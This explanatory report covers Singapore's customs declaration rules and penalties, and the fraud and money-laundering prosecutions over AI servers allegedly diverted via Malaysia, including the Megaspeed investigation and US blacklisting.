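Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Customs Issues Circular on Full Declaration of Product Information* changed the circular's "expects" to "must". "Must" is right for accuracy, since an incorrect declaration is an offence, but it is less clear whether declarations must also be complete. The table of key offences in Singapore Customs' *Import Procedures Overview* mentions an incomplete declaration only for the value of goods on which duty or tax is due. Leaving the brand field blank may therefore not be an offence in itself, although Rajah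 & Tann warned that incomplete declarations can be. Customs can still demand the missing information, and refusing without a lawful excuse can bring a fine of up to S$6,000, six months in prison or both.

More detailed permits do not automatically help American investigators, because the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act makes the information confidential, with exceptions. Customs can give it to a foreign government that is investigating an offence if, among other conditions, the two countries have a treaty or memorandum of understanding, the minister consents, and the same conduct would have been an offence under Singapore's trade laws. A false permit declaration would meet that last condition, but a truthfully declared shipment that broke only US law probably would not. The Act also allows disclosure under certain international agreements or with the written consent of whoever controls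 the goods.

### Penalties for a false declaration

The first three rows of the table come from the *Import Procedures Overview*, and the last from Singapore Customs' *What are the penalties for offences under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act?*

| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration (Regulation of Imports and Exports Act) | S$10,000 | 2 years |
| Incorrect declaration (Customs Act) | S$10,000, or the duty and tax payable if higher | 12 months |
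| Moving goods without a permit, first conviction | S$100,000, or three times the goods' value if higher | 2 years |
| Key strategic goods offences, first conviction | S$100,000, or three times the goods' value if higher | 2 years |

A court can impose both the fine and the prison term. Customs decides each case on its circumstances, and an incorrect declaration may lead only to an advisory or an out-of-court payment, according to Singapore Customs' *Offences and Penalties*. For offences under the import and export law, that payment cannot exceed S$5,000. Directors and managers are also guilty if they consented to the company's offence or their own act or default caused it.

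The maximum fine for a false declaration on a S$4 million consignment of AI servers is S$10,000. If the servers were strategic goods and the company exported them without a permit, the maximum would be S$12 million. Prison is therefore the serious deterrent in the trade laws for servers not listed as strategic goods.

### An invented example: ten servers for Malaysia

Suppose in late 2025 a Singapore company buys ten AI servers from an American supplier for S$400,000 each and sells them to a company in Johor, Malaysia. The servers are not on Singapore's control list, so the seller needs only an ordinary export permit. The table shows two ways to fill in the permit application. The first six rows are the fields in the October circular, and the last row is the field Customs changed in April.

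| Field | Poor declaration | Full declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Goods description | "Computer equipment" | "Rack-mounted AI servers, each with eight Nvidia GPUs" |
| Brand | Blank | The server maker's brand |
| Model | "X800" | "X800", with the model of the GPUs |
| Supplier or manufacturer | Blank | The American supplier's full name |
| End use | "Office use" | "Running AI models in the buyer's data centre in Johor; no further assembly" |
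| General remarks | Blank | Serial numbers of the ten servers |
| Final destination | Malaysia, copied from the invoice | Malaysia, checked against the contract and the installation site |

The poor declaration would give a customs officer looking for AI hardware little reason to pick this shipment out from a load of desktop computers. Its "office use" entry is also false. The full declaration shows the officer what the goods are and includes claims that someone can check.

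Before the company applies for the permit, its screener should ask:

- Who owns the buyer, how long has it been in business, and does it run a data centre?
- Will it use the servers itself, rent them out or resell them, and to whom?
- Does the delivery address have enough power and cooling for ten such machines, or is it a freight forwarder's warehouse?
- Why is the buyer ordering through Singapore when the supplier could ship directly to Malaysia?
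- Does it want installation and maintenance?
- What did our own company tell the American supplier about the end user, and is this sale consistent with it?

Customs' red flags concern the buyer, so they do not prompt traders to ask what the American supplier was told. That question matters because the Singapore company, rather than the buyer, may be the one that lied. If it told the supplier that the servers would stay in Singapore, a complete and truthful permit to ship them to Malaysia would not reveal the lie unless someone compared the permit with the supplier's records.

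Suppose every answer is satisfactory and the servers arrive in Johor, but six months later the buyer sells them to a trader who sends them to China. Neither declaration would reveal the resale, because a Singapore permit records only what the exporter declared when the goods left, and none of the handbook's screening steps takes place after delivery. The full declaration could still help if investigators found one of the servers in China, because they could use its serial number to trace it back to the Singapore seller and the buyer in Johor.

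## How false declarations were investigated and prosecuted

In the server cases, Singapore's prosecutors relied on the Penal Code offence of fraud by false representation (section 424B) rather than the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both.

K Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, described fraud as making false statements to induce people to do what they otherwise would not do, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. A buyer fits that description if it names a false end user to get a supplier to ship servers. A prosecutor can prove the lie without showing that anyone broke American law.

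Prosecutors in Taiwan have taken a similar approach. In August 2026, they indicted nine people on charges including forging documents and breach of trust, in a case involving 130 Supermicro servers, 74 of which reached China (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*).

### The raids and the press conference

On 26 February 2025, police and Customs officers raided 22 locations in Singapore, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The next day prosecutors charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, with conspiring to defraud a server supplier. They also charged a Chinese national, Li Ming, with defrauding a server supplier. Customs was also investigating possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men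 To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The police did not mention the Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

Shanmugam told reporters on 3 March that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip-off, which had not come from any government. He did not know whether the servers, which Dell and Supermicro had supplied, had stayed in Malaysia. He said there was some basis for assuming they had gone elsewhere, but he didn't want to speculate. When a reporter asked whether any chips had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he said he would be happy to share such information at an appropriate time if the government had it.

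Singapore had asked the United States for information and documents because the suppliers had links there, and had asked Malaysia where the servers went next. Shanmugam warned that the final charges would depend on the information Singapore received. He had also told the US that Singapore would support any American investigation if the servers contained controlled items.

He described the case as "unrelated" to speculation about evasion of US controls on Nvidia chips. This is hard to reconcile with his remark soon afterwards that the servers might contain items under those controls. He probably meant that Singapore had not opened the case on behalf of the US, because he immediately went on to call the investigation independent.

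A Nikkei Asia reporter asked whether the government would tighten the law on moving chips and servers across borders. Shanmugam replied that "the issue is not with the law" but with enforcement, and that Singapore had adequate laws for its domestic situation. He did not rule out changing them if more facts emerged. He also said that no single country could deal with a chain of sales that ran through several. The later charges, on which the courts have yet to rule, support his view that the law was adequate, at least for lies told in Singapore.

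### Who was deceived

The minister, Shanmugam, and the prosecutors gave different accounts of who was defrauded. On 3 March, a reporter asked Shanmugam what the false representation was and who had received it. He pointed to customs-related documents and said that declarations about the servers' ultimate destination might have been inaccurate, in which case "our agencies would have been defrauded". But the charges of 27 February named a supplier of servers as the victim.

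Prosecutors kept to that approach on 6 March, when they added charges accusing the men of defrauding Dell and Supermicro by promising that the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users", according to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. "Ultimate consignee" is a term from US export paperwork. The US controls are thus relevant to the Singapore case because suppliers ask their customers for such promises.

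Shanmugam may have had both kinds of deception in mind, since he said he was not being comprehensive. Still, the choice of victim affects the penalty and the evidence needed. A false declaration on an export permit carries up to two years in prison under the trade laws, compared with up to 20 for fraud. Investigators may also need records from Malaysia and beyond to prove that a declared destination was false. To prove that a buyer lied about being the end user, they can look for a resale in Singapore and evidence that the buyer planned it from the start.

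The charges concern what companies told their suppliers, so an accurate customs permit is no defence for a trader. The two Customs circulars of 2025 were mostly about what companies tell the government and what they ask their buyers, although the April advisory also warned against fraud in general.

By March 2025, the case involved more than $390 million, of which $250 million related to Woon and Wei, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025). That would leave about $140 million for Li. A judge upheld bail of between S$600,000 and S$1 million.

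### The charges of April and July 2026

More than a year passed before prosecutors charged anyone else. On 2 April 2026, they accused Jenny Lim of conspiring with Wei and Woon in 2024 to mislead Dell into believing that Aperia International would be the end user of its servers, according to The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026). Wei was then chief executive of the Aperia Group, Lim its chief financial officer and Woon its head of sales, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026).

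In July prosecutors brought further charges against all four people and charged companies for the first time in these investigations. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) gives the fullest account of the alleged deception. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Lim and Woon allegedly told the suppliers Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user. The companies face charges because the three allegedly made these statements as key officers of those companies.

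Li's case involves a different company, Luxuriate Your Life, which police say he controlled. In November 2023 he allegedly lied to Supermicro by saying that he was an employee of the company and that it would hold the servers and lease them to others, rather than use the computing power itself. Renting out servers is a normal business, and a supplier might accept it more readily than a resale because the machines stay with a known owner.

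The table includes the charges of November 2026, described below. All of them are allegations.

| Accused | Position | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Fraud, and three counts of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Eight counts of fraud, one of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Eight counts of fraud, one of money laundering |
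| Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II) | The Aperia Group | Eight counts of fraud in total |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Two counts of fraud, one of fraudulent trading and two of abetting other offences |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer of Supermicro servers | Two counts of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 counts linked to money laundering |
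| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Buyers of servers from Aperia International | Money laundering |

The money-laundering charges concern the alleged profits. Police say that Wei put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million, and that he, Lim and Woon received smaller amounts of criminal proceeds in their personal bank accounts. Police obtained an order barring the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, bringing the total frozen or seized to about S$56 million. These measures preserve the assets while the case continues and do not establish that the money came from crime.

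In the July release, the police did not mention Nvidia, China or American export controls. They did not need to, because the charges depend on what the accused told the suppliers. Some press reports go further. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reports that Wei pleaded not guilty and describes the case as one of servers rerouted to China. The servers may have gone there, but the police did not accuse him of sending them there. By mid-November, neither the police nor the ministry had announced a conviction in any of the server cases.

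### A buyer further down the chain

On 13 November 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced charges against a fifth person and two more companies in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). The companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of both companies.

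News reports differed on which offence Shi was charged with. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported at one point that Shi had consented to fraud by false representation, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) described the charges as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. CNA's version fits the penalty AsiaOne gave, which was up to ten years in prison and a S$500,000 fine for each charge. That is the maximum for money laundering, while the maximum prison term for fraud is 20 years.

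The distinction matters because it extends the law to people who never spoke to the supplier. The prosecution's argument has two steps:

1. Aperia International obtained the servers by fraud, so the servers themselves are benefits of crime.
2. Shi had reasonable grounds to believe this when his companies acquired them.

If a court accepts both steps of the case against Shi, a middleman in Singapore could go to prison for buying servers from someone who had lied to Dell, even if the middleman made no false statement. The first step depends on the fraud charged against the Aperia defendants, so their acquittal would weaken the case against Shi. The two cases may also support each other. If Aperia International did sell 917 servers to other companies, that is evidence against its alleged claim to be the end user. The company could still reply that it meant to use the servers when it ordered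 them and later changed its plans.

### Customs' own cases

None of the charges police have described are under the Customs Act or the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, the two laws under which Customs was investigating in February 2025. Customs may still be working on that part of the case, or prosecutors may have seen little point in adding charges with much lower penalties.

Singapore Customs' 2025 annual report appears to show that the agency detected 414 "trade regulation and export control" cases in 2025, the year of the two circulars, down 22% from 533 in 2024. The agency does not separate export control from other trade offences, so cases involving strategic goods could have risen while the total fell. The director-general wrote that Customs had moved beyond checking individual transactions towards profiling and auditing companies, which may also help explain the decline. Customs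 issued more than 9.3 million permits in 2025, about 22,600 for each case detected in this category.

The report's ten enforcement stories cover goods including cigarettes, beer, undervalued cars and undeclared Pokémon cards, but none concerns chips. One shows how investigators can uncover a false declaration. Ayzo, a freight forwarder, applied for permits to move goods from Dubai to Australia through Singapore, using another company's registration number without its knowledge. Customs became suspicious when Ayzo could not produce the export bills of lading, and alerted the Australian authorities, who found more than 10 million cigarettes in a shipment declared as "Gym Rubber Matting". A Singapore court fined Ayzo S$36,000 in July 2025 for misusing two companies' numbers and failing to keep documents.

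In that case, the decisive evidence came from the country where the goods arrived. Singapore's investigators needed the same kind of help with servers but say they received little.

### Megaspeed

Singapore's police and Customs began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre firm and large buyer of Nvidia hardware, in February 2025. In October 2025 the police said only that they were looking into possible breaches of local law. On 12 November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs said that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

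American investigators were already looking into Megaspeed. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore first learned of the American interest on 24 June 2025, the day US officers inspected the company. If so, both governments had been investigating Megaspeed for about four months without Singapore knowing. That is hard to reconcile with the close cooperation ministers had described in February and March.

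The ministry called the inspection a voluntary check, while the American departments called it an "enforcement action" they had carried out with Singaporean officers.

On the same day, the police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence relating to the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning instead of seeking a charge, barred her from returning to Singapore and gave back her passport. The ministry said it had handled other cases similarly.

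The police concluded that there was insufficient evidence before they had received all the information they had asked for, and they had said that they could not establish the facts without records from other countries. Their conclusion therefore doesn't show that the declarations were accurate. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

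Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to take a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could show whether the chips are now where the company says they are, but would be less useful for establishing where they were before.

### Supermicro and the requests to Washington

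The ministry complained mainly about Supermicro, which it said had given only "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with US authorities at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and from September the police repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. By November 2026 the police had received limited information or help concerning the company.

Gerut reported Supermicro's reply that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer". This does not contradict the ministry, which had called Supermicro relevant to its investigations but had not said that it sold to Megaspeed directly. The servers could have passed through another buyer. Supermicro also said that it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials, voluntarily provided information and engaged with all of Singapore's requests. Saying that it engaged with requests is a weaker claim than saying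 that it fully cooperated, so both accounts could be true.

Singapore's prosecutors name Supermicro as a victim of fraud. In the US, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others in March 2026 with helping to route about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in South-East Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, while one co-defendant pleaded guilty in October. US prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says it was a victim of the scheme.

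No source links Liaw to the sales to Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life. But if anyone at a supplier knew who the real buyer was, a defendant could argue that the supplier was not deceived. Both sides in the Singapore cases therefore have reason to want the suppliers' internal records.

US authorities have not publicly answered Singapore's complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department told the Straits Times it had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department referred the newspaper to its announcement of Liaw's arrest. The joint statement of 16 November does not mention Supermicro. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, had discussed Megaspeed with US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau a few days earlier. They agreed to keep communicating but disclosed no next steps.

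### The US blacklisting

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), anyone supplying them with goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. This requirement is stricter than the general licence rule that took effect for Singapore four days earlier, because it applies to all such goods rather than only advanced chips.

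The department listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were taking part in diverting advanced computing goods or would do so, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The department did not say that any diversion had taken place. A Singapore prosecutor would have to prove a particular false statement in court, so the US could blacklist the company on evidence that might not support a charge in Singapore.

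Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded the next day that Singapore was examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). He did not say that Singapore would apply the US listing, so a local reseller that openly supplied Megaspeed with unlisted servers would probably be accountable only to the US authorities.
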